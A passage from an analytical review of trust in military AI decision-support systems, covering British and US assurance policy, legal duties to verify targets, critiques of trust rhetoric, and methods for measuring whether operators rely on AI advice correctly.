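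The steps that apply most directly to decision support are only recommendations. A team could follow the compulsory steps in this table and still give an operator no second source to compare with the machine's advice.

The Ministry of Defence is stricter about who can approve a system. Teams rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks, after allowing for safeguards. The part of the ministry that runs a project can usually approve minor and moderate risks, but major ones need approval at a defence-wide level. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. Anyone running a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must take it out of use until the appropriate level has reviewed it. The ministry forbids adopting an application if nobody can assure it well enough for its risk.

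The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision. It relies on tests of the system's overall performance and does not demand that operators understand every output. It wants training to include unusual cases that put the operator and the machine under strain, so that operators can calibrate their trust.

The ministry calls the directive an "ideal end state" and admits that many of the supporting tools are still in development. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry's components have now nominated senior officers responsible for AI, according to *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a handbook for practitioners now sets out what evidence teams need and when to refer a problem upwards. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement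 for the AI Era* finds that the duty to monitor systems has not yet become concrete contract terms, even though a system that tested well can fail six months into use. Without such terms, a supplier may not have to provide the data needed for monitoring.

### What Razin and Alexander tell testers about trust

Razin, who like Tate worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote their paper for testers. They advise against designing systems to maximise trust, because this leads to overtrust. Vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, so testers should measure both trust and trustworthiness independently.

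Razin and Alexander also call it a myth that greater transparency automatically produces more trust. If a system performs badly, seeing clearly how it works ought to make people trust it less. Explanations can also add to an operator's workload, and research suggests that users often do not examine them critically. Even an inaccurate explanation may reassure users simply because it is there. In Razin and Alexander's view, knowing what a system is for and when to expect it to work matters more for operators than knowing exactly how it works. The limits in an assurance case provide that information.

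Razin and Alexander also want testers to keep studying users' trust as the system and its surroundings change. On this point they are closer to the calibration view than a strict reading of "evidence first" would suggest.

### When the system keeps changing

An assurance case works best for a system that doesn't change after testing, but software agents do change. They pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may remember earlier actions. In June 2026 the US defense department launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

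Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods could support a promise like that. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system behaves repeatably, that evidence about it stays current, and that tests of separate parts are evidence about the whole. All eight hold less well for agents, so the argument connecting the tests to the claim breaks down, even if the tests are sound and the claim is clear.

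Small errors can accumulate. If an agent must get 20 steps right in a row and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will succeed only about 82% of the time. An agent that stores memories also changes slightly from week to week, so testers cannot simply add this month's clean record to last month's.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that narrower claims remain possible if the methods mature. A command might be unable to show that an agent gives good advice in general, but it could show that the agent can read only five named databases and cannot send an order. Richard and colleagues recommend covering what the command cannot show with continued monitoring, a date or event after which the evidence expires, and a named owner for the remaining risk. They leave open how to test whether people can supervise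 agents, so Tate's condition about users remains largely unproven for agents.

### Is assurance too slow?

Critics object that assurance takes too long and produces systems that nobody uses. Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz warned in 2020 that testing must not become a "barrier to fielding" AI in time to be useful, and Plummer expects engineers' assurance to produce brittle systems or ones that never fully enter service. For the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the defense department itself asked the Defense Science Board to study ways to speed up testing. The department also acknowledges in its guidebook that assurance cases take time and money, become complicated, and may still leave people unsure how much confidence the cases justify.

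Delay can also lead to deaths. If General Conley was right that an AI tool saved many aircraft over Iran, another six months of testing might have meant losing some of them.

Supporters of assurance reply that poor evidence causes delay too, because an authority that doesn't know what a system will do has good reason to hesitate. Tate predicted in 2021 that developers would soon have systems whose use was limited because people couldn't establish how trustworthy they were, not because the systems were untrustworthy. Jin and Kapusta (2025), who propose an assurance framework for the defense department, also blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about testing and assurance.

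Much of the delay comes from leaving tests until the end. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, want the defense department to treat testing as a process that starts when development does, rather than as a single event. Developers can also separate critical code from the rest, so that a change to a menu does not require the same tests as a change to target recognition. This would help a project like Maven, whose developers changed the software about every 90 days.

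An authority also does not have to wait for a perfect system. The British directive allows teams to argue that AI is no riskier than the technology or human judgement it replaces. A command could approve the target-recognition aid for the desert as soon as it matched unaided analysts there, and decide on towns later.

Tate's definition already counts a system that nobody uses as a failure, because a machine is useless if people ignore it or turn it off. Britain requires developers to involve users in design and testing, which should reveal an unusable tool before the ministry buys thousands of copies.

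These replies deal better with the charge of needless delay than with the problem of wartime, when a commander may have to choose between a barely tested tool and none at all. An assurance case can't supply the missing evidence, but it can record what nobody has tested, who accepted the risk and when they must review the decision.

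## The case that talk of trust serves adoption

Supporters of adoption, calibration and assurance disagree about when people should trust a system, but they all start with a system that somebody wants to field. Critics think this leaves out more important questions. Political critics argue that talk of trust distracts from what armed forces will do with the systems. Lawyers warn that an operator who has learned to accept a machine's output may be breaking the law of war. Two computer scientists argue that calibration is the wrong goal for decisions whose aims and options are unclear.

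### Trust in American, British and Australian documents

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article in *Critical Military Studies*, makes the political argument. It examines what the armed forces, defence ministries and defence scientists of the United States, Britain and Australia have published about robotics, autonomous systems and AI. The documents include military doctrine, strategies written for the public, and research such as the Defense Science Board's 2016 study.

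Many military AI strategies present trust as a means of getting systems into service. The US defense department's strategy for responsible AI states that trust "enables rapid adoption and operationalization of new technology". Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy calls trust a "fundamental, cross-cutting enabler" of using AI on a large scale. It also says that an immediate challenge is to stop ethical issues and questions of trust from impeding AI development that the ministry already considers responsible and ethical.

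Other documents take trust for granted. The Royal Australian Navy says it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". A diagram in the Australian Army's strategy shows a progression from limited robotics on existing platforms to "Trusted Autonomy" that replaces those platforms. The article argues that such documents discount every other future. Those futures would include one where the systems prove untrustworthy and the forces do without them.

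Officials also tend to define trust and ethics in terms of each other. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, an Australian report, counts trust as one of the five parts of ethical AI and also says trustworthy AI must be ethical. It does include a checklist and a risk matrix, which give developers something more definite to work with.

Finally, the documents contrast trustworthy democracies with less scrupulous enemies. Advisers to the US Navy wrote in 2017 that adversaries would almost certainly accept a lower level of trust in their own autonomous systems. Kate Devitt, a former chief scientist of Australia's research centre for trusted autonomous systems, said that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie".

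The article mainly argues that the focus on making systems trusted and ethical displaces the question of whom armed forces will use them against, and for what purpose. Suppose a tool recommends which bridges, barracks and power stations in a city to destroy. Testers could find that its recommendations are accurate and that operators trust it to the right degree. Neither finding would help anyone decide whether to bomb the city, or whether to spare a power station that also supplies its hospitals.

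In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives a reason to worry about adoption even when the software works. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces leave many alone, partly because they lack the capacity to attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if operators judged every recommendation perfectly, the force could lawfully destroy far more than before. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether armed forces in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

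### What the article takes from Zehfuss and Pink

The article builds on work by Maja Zehfuss, who argued in 2018 that the West's commitment to ethical war had served "to legitimize war and even enhance its violence". She explains that people treat ethics as separate from politics. Once a weapon is precise enough to seem ethical, objections to the war itself can seem already answered. Zehfuss calls this the politics of ethics, and the article argues that there is also a politics of trust.

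Its account of how trust leads to acceptance comes from Sarah Pink, an anthropologist who studies civilian technology such as automated transport. Pink says engineers, companies and policymakers commonly reason that if designers put human ethics into a machine, people will trust it, and that if people trust it, they will accept and adopt it. She calls this "extractivist ethics" because it treats ethics as a resource to extract and use as bait for trust. On this view, trust is a step towards an outcome the planners have already chosen, and people's reasons for withholding trust become a problem for the planners to solve.

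Pink's chain closely fits the American strategy, in which ethical AI is supposed to produce appropriate trust, and trust is supposed to produce rapid adoption. But unlike passengers, who can refuse to get into a self-driving car, soldiers had to use the early Patriot control panel whether they trusted it or not. The chain probably applies better to these documents' other audiences, such as voters and allies, who can refuse their support. A British policy paper says that the ministry must be ethical "and be seen to be ethical".

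### What documents cannot show

The article focuses on documents that use the language of trust prominently. It can therefore show how officials write about trust, but not how large a part trust plays in defence policy as a whole. By its own account, it also does not trace the effect of this language on military practice or policy decisions. Practice may differ from the language, for example when an official writes "trusted autonomy" in a strategy while an engineer in the same ministry adds a warning to a targeting display because operators were approving too many of the system's errors.

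A government may also have considered whom to fight even if its technology strategy doesn't address the question, since legislatures debate wars and commanders write rules of engagement. The critics could reply that the choice of what to develop comes earlier and limits what is possible later. A ministry that funds software to find targets, but not software to warn civilians, has made a political decision even if its strategy discusses only trust.

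Another difficulty is that the article groups robotics, autonomous systems and AI together. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to others, and that critics should specify which system they mean. The Australian Army's "Trusted Autonomy" concerns machines that act. A map that highlights vehicles for an analyst raises different questions, since the analyst can reject each highlight.

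Some of the documents also call for appropriate trust, not simply more trust. The critics can fairly point out that the American strategy, like the Defense Science Board, values appropriate trust partly because it speeds up adoption. But a trust programme funded for that reason could still make operators better at catching errors.

Giving up research on trust because of its political uses would also weaken the critics' case. Overtrust is one of the dangers they fear most, and nobody can tell how common it is without comparing what operators accept with what they should have accepted.

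### The duty to verify a target

The legal argument does not depend on what officials mean by trust. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers this rule likely to be customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, and lawyers consider both humanitarian and military factors when they apply it.

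Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the common description of decision-support software as a mere aid to human judgement. They use Israel's reported practice in Gaza as their case and argue that such software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets. This can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that the law expects people to make. The operator who approves a strike may no longer be verifying anything.

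The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position in its observations published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned. It says that people must decide whether a target is lawful, and that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law. One danger is that a single program may combine several analyses that people used to do separately. The operator can then judge only whether to trust the result, and may have no way to examine it more closely, even if willing to.

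An analyst could have well-calibrated trust in a tool and still fail to meet this duty. Suppose a tool proposes 100 buildings as military targets and is right about 95 of them. An analyst who knows this and approves all 100 has well-calibrated trust, but has also approved attacks on five civilian buildings. Suppose also that checking recent satellite images would reveal four of the five mistakes and take five minutes per building, or a little over eight hours in all. That is surely feasible for strikes planned days ahead, so an analyst who skipped the check would probably not have done what Article 57 requires. The check might not be feasible if a target were a launcher about to fire.

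Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if a party deliberately shortens the time for verification, it cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions.

Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, rely on a different rule, the law of war's ban on "adverse distinction". Adverse distinction means applying the law's protections less favourably to people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Developers might, for instance, train a system on data that treats devout Muslims as extremists. Operators who trust the output without question could then approve decisions that they would have challenged from a colleague. If the system keeps learning from its own uncorrected output, the bias grows. Bode and Bhila also cite research suggesting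 that people can absorb a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system.

Average figures for trust would not reveal this problem. An operator's trust could match a tool's overall accuracy even if the tool made most of its mistakes about people from one neighbourhood. In Lee and See's terms, the operator's trust would have poor resolution, and the people of that neighbourhood would suffer the harm.

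It is less certain how often operators do stop checking. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars often assume automation bias without evidence. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, people approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human analyst than when it came from software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky warns against drawing too much from a single study, but the result is a good reason to test the legal critics' assumption, and testing it requires research on trust.

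Wolf identifies a different gap in the legal debate, which has concentrated on the human operator. Mistakes can occur much earlier, when a force decides which groups of people count as lawful targets or which features identify them. If it treats anyone driving a pickup truck near a front line as a fighter, an analyst may correctly identify every truck and still help to kill farmers. Wolf therefore argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a precaution could reduce such mistakes.

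None of this makes the software unlawful. The ICRC says it may help commanders meet their obligation to consider all available information. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review that Bode co-wrote, adds that such systems could help warn civilians in danger to flee. The ICRC wants operators to be able to understand and challenge outputs, compare them with another source, and have enough time to deliberate. A good calibration programme would teach or test much of this. The legal argument therefore strongly favours programmes that teach operators when to doubt over those that only raise trust.

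### Benk and Sokol's objection to calibration

Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right, and the hiker follows its advice, but the path has no trees for shelter. The hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified, yet it had little to do with whether the decision was good. Waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced might have been better than taking either path.

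They distinguish "small-world" problems, in which people can list the possible situations and consequences, from "large-world" problems, in which some of these cannot be known in advance. Recognising a tank in a clear photograph is close to a small-world problem. Deciding whether to attack a town this week is a large-world one, because nobody can list everything the enemy, the weather and the town's inhabitants might do.

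They argue that calibration makes assumptions that hold only in small worlds. It needs a known right answer and a stable standard for judging the AI, but an AI can change its user's beliefs and goals during the decision. It also needs the aims and options to be settled already, so that the only remaining question is whether to trust the recommendation.

They propose looking at three levels of decision. The military examples here are invented.

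| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which option is best? | Which of two bridges should the force attack? |
| Strategy | How should the decision-maker choose? | Should the commander follow the software, send a scout or wait? |
| Structure | What are the goals, options and criteria? | Is the aim to destroy the enemy's brigade or to make it withdraw? |

Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which is only one of several strategies. Others include adopting a rule in advance and moving in small steps. Benk and Sokol want people and AI systems to work out together what is uncertain at each level, and they want researchers to judge the quality of that process as well as its outcome.

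An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a military version of the problem, which it calls the "triage trap". Software highlights one building and filters out the alternatives before the commander sees them. This differs from automation bias because the commander has not given the wrong weight to any visible option. Comparing the commander's trust with the accuracy of the highlighted targets would not reveal the trap.

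Benk and Sokol are persuasive about what calibration leaves out, but their alternative is only a sketch. They report no experiment, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success, even if the process behind it was sound. Others have tried to fix calibration by defining it more rigorously with statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only after someone has decided what the problem is.

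Their proposal would face further difficulties in war. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide cannot negotiate its goals with a computer. When there is more time, software that helps a commander define the aims of an operation would have far more influence than software that labels trucks, and there would be no known correct answers to show when the commander trusted it too much. Commanders could reduce this danger by writing down their own aims and options before consulting the software.

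Benk and Sokol do not reject calibration for well-defined problems, which many military tools handle. Their third level is close to the political critics' question about what a system is for, but it concerns the decision-maker's goals, while the critics ask whether those goals are acceptable.

### Standing procedures

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, respond to the fear that decision-support software will turn operators into passive recipients of its output. They say people often blame the software for what is more accurately human error. They make an exception for standing procedures that tell operators to carry out recommendations without thinking critically. If procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the result to decisions high in the organisation, not to an operator's automation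 bias. They suggest that Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats overtrust as a built-in effect of the software or a weakness of every operator. Accepting it also means accepting much of what the critics say about institutions. Suppose a command orders analysts to treat every vehicle as hostile if the tool gives it a score of at least 80 per cent. An analyst may know that as many as one in five vehicles at that threshold will be harmless, say so on a questionnaire, and still approve them all because of the order. The analyst's trust is well calibrated. Testers who looked only at behaviour might diagnose automation bias and recommend more training, which would not change what the analyst approves.

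The concession is useful in practice because an order has an author, and a command can rewrite it much faster than it can retrain thousands of analysts. But investigators have to look for the order. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) warns that "human error", the explanation reportedly given in an internal US report on a strike in Iran, can hide the chain of data collection, analysis and classification behind the final decision.

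Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the effect of procedures in laboratory experiments with teams. Researchers might order one team to follow the tool above a certain score and leave another team, with the same tool and training, free to decide. That would test the critics' claim about institutions better than another count of the word "trust" in strategy documents. To connect the result to adoption, researchers would also have to find out who sets such thresholds in real commands and whether pressure to use the system influences the thresholds they set.

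## Whether measured trust shows that operators rely on a system correctly

Researchers who test standing procedures, training courses or new displays need to distinguish operators who judge a system's advice well from those who merely accept it. Many of their measures cannot do this. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that most had measured people's attitudes or their willingness to adopt a system, and that none had used a formal analysis of calibration.

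### Two operators who accept 90 per cent of the advice

Suppose a system labels vehicles as military or civilian and is right in 90 of 100 cases. Operator A accepts the 90 right labels and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Operator B accepts nine labels in ten, whether they are right or wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
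| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance when right minus acceptance when wrong | 100 points | 0 points |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 82 |

The two operators have the same acceptance and override rates. These rates also match the system's accuracy, so a tester who compared overall reliance with overall performance would call both well calibrated.

The last two rows show how the operators differ. Operator A accepts 100 per cent of the right labels and none of the wrong ones, a difference of 100 percentage points. Operator B accepts 90 per cent of each, a difference of zero, because B's choices don't depend on whether the system is right. The operators also differ in final accuracy. With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so A makes 100 correct decisions. B makes 82, fewer than the 90 that would result from accepting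 every label.

Testers need to measure both accuracy and the difference. An operator who accepted everything would be more accurate than B but would still have a difference of zero. If there were five possible labels instead of two, an operator might reject a wrong label and then choose another wrong one. Rejecting the first label would increase the difference, but the final decision would be no more accurate.

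The difference between the rates at which an operator accepts right and wrong advice also does not show which mistakes the operator makes. An operator who accepts 80 per cent of right advice and no wrong advice scores 80 points, and so does one who accepts all the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice. These two operators are not equally dangerous if the advice is about whom to attack, so testers should publish both rates as well as the difference.

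Ten errors are also very few to judge an operator by. An operator who catches all ten could still accept wrong advice up to about 26 per cent of the time (the 95 per cent upper confidence bound). If a system is right 99 times in 100, testers would need about 1,000 ordinary cases to see ten errors. They can plant errors to save time, but operators who see more errors than usual may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

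### When the operator would have agreed anyway

People may accept an AI's advice without being influenced by it. Researchers therefore often ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's, and let them revise theirs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of the change: the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's.

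Neither score depends on who was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios that do, both calculated only from cases where the person and the AI first disagreed:

Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to a right answer ÷ times the AI was right and the person was wrong

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

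Suppose an analyst and the vehicle system disagree in 20 cases. The system is right in 15 and the analyst in 5. The analyst switches to the system's answer in 12 of the 15 and keeps their own answer in 2 of the 5. Relative AI reliance is 80 per cent and relative self-reliance is 40 per cent, so this analyst defers too often when the system is wrong.

The acceptance rate in this example is 95 per cent, but in 80 of the 95 acceptances the analyst already agreed with the system. If the system is right in 90 of the 100 cases, the analyst finishes with 89 correct answers, up from 80 without help but one below the system alone.

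*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the results into one number by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. This measure fails for a person who never follows wrong advice, because the divisor is zero.

Asking operators for their own answer before they see the system's takes time that an air defence crew does not have. It also does not suit software that picks one building out of thousands, because the analyst has no opinion about that building until the software highlights it.

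### Questionnaires

All the measures that separate A from B require testers to know which advice was right. Questionnaires do not, which is probably one reason they are so popular. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe 30 ways of measuring trust and found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, typically a single item asking how much the person trusted the system. Some of the established scales are:

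| Scale | Length | Sample item or question |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale (2000) | 12 items, rated 1 to 7 | "The system is dependable" |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 items, rated 1 to 7 | "I understand the system's limitations" |
| Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale | 40 items, or a short form of 14 | What percentage of the time will the machine behave in a given way? |
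| Lee and Moray's question (1994) | 1 item, with another on self-confidence | "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" |

Lee and Moray's question about self-confidence is useful because people tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. An expert and a novice could therefore give a tool the same trust score but rely on it to very different degrees.

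AI researchers use Jian's scale more than any other. Seven of its items are about trust and five are about distrust, and researchers often reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether that average makes sense. They showed 1,485 people videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot, each working well in one video and badly in another. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that the sky was brown.

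The answers did not fit a single scale from distrust to trust. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well by every statistical test. An operator who answers 6 to every item, reporting both strong trust and strong distrust, gets a combined score of 4.3, while one who answers 4 to every item gets 4.0. The first operator may trust a tool to find vehicles but fear what it will do with civilian ones, and the combined score makes this operator look almost indifferent. The Army Research Laboratory has re-analysed data on trust in machines using separate scores for trust and distrust.

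Trust scores on the questionnaire did differ between good and bad systems, and whether the AI in the video worked well accounted for 45 per cent of their variation. But anyone could see the AI's failures in the video, while a targeting tool's errors may look exactly like its successes.

TOAST comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit where Tate and Razin worked. Four of its items cover respondents' views of how well they understand the system, and five cover their views of how well it performs. Respondents can be wrong about both. An operator who mistakenly believes that a tool works at dusk may sincerely agree with "I understand the system's limitations" and so score higher.

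Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores matched what people did. They had 294 online participants sort full bullet cartridges from empty casings, with an automated assistant that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. At first participants decided for each item whether to let the assistant sort it. Later they had to hand over four items at a time or sort all four themselves, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for errors.

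Final TOAST scores had almost no correlation with a measure of how participants' reliance changed as the penalties rose (r = −0.03). Scores fell between the two stages by similar amounts for both assistants, though neither had become less accurate. Something about the new task, perhaps the penalties or the loss of case-by-case control, had lowered people's trust.

The experiment is a limited guide to soldiers' behaviour. Participants earned a dollar or two, and the penalties were only points. They could not see an object until they took over from the assistant, so they had no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment could therefore measure how much they relied on the assistant, but not whether they relied on it correctly.

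*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites studies in which trust and reliance diverged, including one whose researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". In one experiment that Fike and colleagues reviewed, people's stated trust in an AI fell after it made errors, but their reliance on it fell less.

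A questionnaire can still help explain behaviour. If an analyst accepts every recommendation from a tool, a low trust score would suggest that workload or orders are the cause, and more training about the tool's errors might not help. For this reason, Kohn and colleagues recommend using questionnaires together with behavioural measures, as do Razin and Alexander. But two operators could both rate their trust at 6 out of 7 for different reasons, one because the tool is usually right and that operator can spot the exceptions, and the other out of habit.

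### Checking, timing and physiological signals

Testers can also record how operators reach a decision, such as whether an analyst opened the satellite image before approving a target, and for how long. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers usually take frequent checking as a sign of distrust and fast acceptance as a sign of trust, but warn that workload affects both. An analyst with 40 targets waiting may approve the next one quickly without trusting the software.

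The law of war may require an analyst to check a target, so an analyst who checks every one may be meeting that duty rather than distrusting the system. Decision times are more useful for ruling out a check than for confirming one. An analyst who approved a strike four seconds after it appeared did not have time to compare three images, but one who took four minutes may have been working carefully or doing something else.

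Physiological measures are supposed to reveal what people cannot or will not report. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* gives the main argument for them, which is that two people can both decide to rely on a system while holding opposite views of it.

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | People look less often at automation they trust | A busy operator also looks less often |
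| Skin conductance | Sweating falls when a trusted partner shares the work | Fear, effort and excitement also change it |
| Heart rate and its variability | Less stress means more trust | Researchers have had limited success with it |
| Brain activity | Some patterns follow a machine's unexpected errors | It needs special equipment, and the methods are still exploratory |

Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a support for other measures, and advise against relying mainly on skin conductance or heart-rate variability. Those two signals would be even less reliable measures of trust in combat, because an operator under fire will sweat regardless of what the software does. Eye tracking could help an instructor by showing that operator B never looked at the vehicles, but it could not show that nine of the accepted labels were wrong.

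### Scoring calibration with contextual bandits

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a more objective score, based on results instead of feelings. They give each decision a reward, add up the rewards that a team of people and AI earned, and subtract the total from what the team could have earned with the best possible decisions:

T = |Σ best possible reward − Σ actual reward|

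T is called the trust calibration distance, and a T of zero means perfect calibration. If each correct decision earns one point, T is the number of wrong decisions, so operator A would have a distance of 0 and operator B a distance of 18.

They also propose an indicator that would show a team, before each decision, whose opinion to trust. It uses a contextual bandit, a type of learning algorithm named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines to choose from has to learn from the winnings which one pays best. In the contextual version, the gambler first gets information that may help predict the payouts.

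Here each machine is a possible answer. The algorithm receives the facts of the case, the person's opinion and the AI's, and estimates which answer will earn the highest reward. The indicator marks opinions that match this answer as ones to trust and the rest as ones to distrust. Once the result is known, the algorithm updates its estimates. It therefore optimises the reward from decisions and does not try to measure anyone's state of mind.

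Henrique and Santos tested three such algorithms on records from three earlier experiments. In the first experiment, 1,169 people predicted whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. In the second, 1,096 people estimated the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy videos. The table gives the share of the maximum reward in one set of results from each experiment.

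| Decision | AI alone | People with AI | Best bandit algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, high human–AI agreement | 70% | 64% | 94% |
| Defendants, advice shown after a first estimate | 60% | 58% | 68% |
| Colonoscopy | 73% | 69% | 91% |

The colonoscopy scoring deducted a point for each wrong diagnosis, so these figures understate accuracy. The endoscopists with AI were right about 85 per cent of the time, and the best algorithm about 96 per cent.

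Henrique and Santos report improvements of 10 to 38 per cent, which roughly matches the gains over the AI alone. Their results give gains of about 14 to 51 per cent over people using the AI.

These large improvements come from replaying old decisions. Nobody saw the indicator, so the results do not show whether people would have followed it. Anyone who did see it would have to decide how far to trust the indicator as well as the AI.

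The results also depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. A different algorithm performed best on each set of data, and the decision-tree version that did best on defendants earned only 40 per cent of the maximum on the speed-dating data in the table, far less than people did. A command would have to choose an algorithm before knowing which would perform best. Henrique and Santos suggest trying the algorithms on earlier or simulated data first.

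The colonoscopy test may also have been easier than a real deployment. It contained 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 growths, about 17 each, and the algorithm went through the diagnoses in random order, learning from the results as it went. It may therefore have used what it learned from one doctor's diagnosis of a growth on another doctor's diagnosis of the same growth.

The score's name is also misleading, because the distance measures the quality of the team's decisions, and trust is only one factor in that. If an operator rightly rejects the AI's answer but then chooses another wrong one, the distance grows even though the distrust was justified. An operator who accepts everything from the vehicle system has a distance of 10, better than B's 18, without showing any more ability to tell good advice from bad.

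### Why combat often does not supply the answers

The bandit needs the result of each decision, which researchers call ground truth. Henrique and Santos assume that it receives results immediately and accurately, but acknowledge that in practice they may arrive late, contain errors or never arrive. The simpler measures also need ground truth, though it can arrive later.

In a war, the facts needed to judge whether an operator was right to accept or reject a recommendation are often missing. A strike can destroy the evidence of what a building was used for, and the site may be in enemy territory. If an analyst rejects a recommendation to strike a vehicle and it drives away, nobody may ever find out what it was. The coalition could identify Patriot's errors in 2003 because the aircraft were its own, but it would have had more trouble identifying a mistaken strike on a farmer's truck.

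Which answers are missing also depends on what the operator decided. Suppose investigators establish the truth about every label an operator accepted, but none that the operator rejected. Operator A's record is 90 correct out of 90. An overcautious operator who accepts only 45 of those 90 correct labels and rejects everything else also has a perfect record, which doesn't show that the operator rejected half of the correct labels.

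Investigators may also repeat the original error. If they decide whether a house was a command post from the same misleading intelligence file the software used, they will probably reach the same wrong answer. It would be better for a separate team to re-examine a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, using later intelligence and without knowing what the operator decided. Some cases would remain unresolved, and the team should publish how many.

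Exercises avoid most of these difficulties because the organisers know what they put in the field. But *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) points out that a laboratory cannot realistically or ethically recreate the risks of war. An operator who catches nine planted errors in ten at a desk may catch fewer when a missile is approaching. Testers can narrow this gap by adding noise, fatigue and time pressure, but they cannot know how much of it remains.

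### What a valid test would report

A test that could tell calibration from acceptance would need to report at least the following:

- how often operators accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, with the number of cases behind each rate
- the accuracy of final decisions, compared with operators working alone and with the system alone
- the same figures for each important condition, such as desert by day and towns at dusk
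- what operators checked, how long they took and how heavy their workload was
- how testers established the right answers, and how many cases they could not resolve

Trust scores would be a useful addition, because they could help explain the results. They could not replace any item on the list.

Most published military work falls well short of showing that operators rely on a system correctly. Mezzacappa and colleagues, whose Army trials included 114 soldiers, doubted that their questionnaire clearly measured trust, and they did not report results for the reliance they recorded in simulation. DARPA's delegation test measures which decision-maker medics prefer in cases that have no agreed right answer.

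A study from the defence industry probably comes closest. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had 28 people, 11 of them with military service, direct simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. The software suggested routes, switching between good and poor advice every three minutes without warning. Poor routes could send a drone outside the search area or through smoke.

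Participants read 81 per cent of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. After reading them, they accepted good advice much more than poor advice, with averages of 0.71 and 0.26. If these are shares of the recommendations, the gap is 45 percentage points, compared with zero for operator B and 100 for operator A. They could instead be the average number of recommendations accepted in each three-minute block, in which case they do not give the rates a tester needs.

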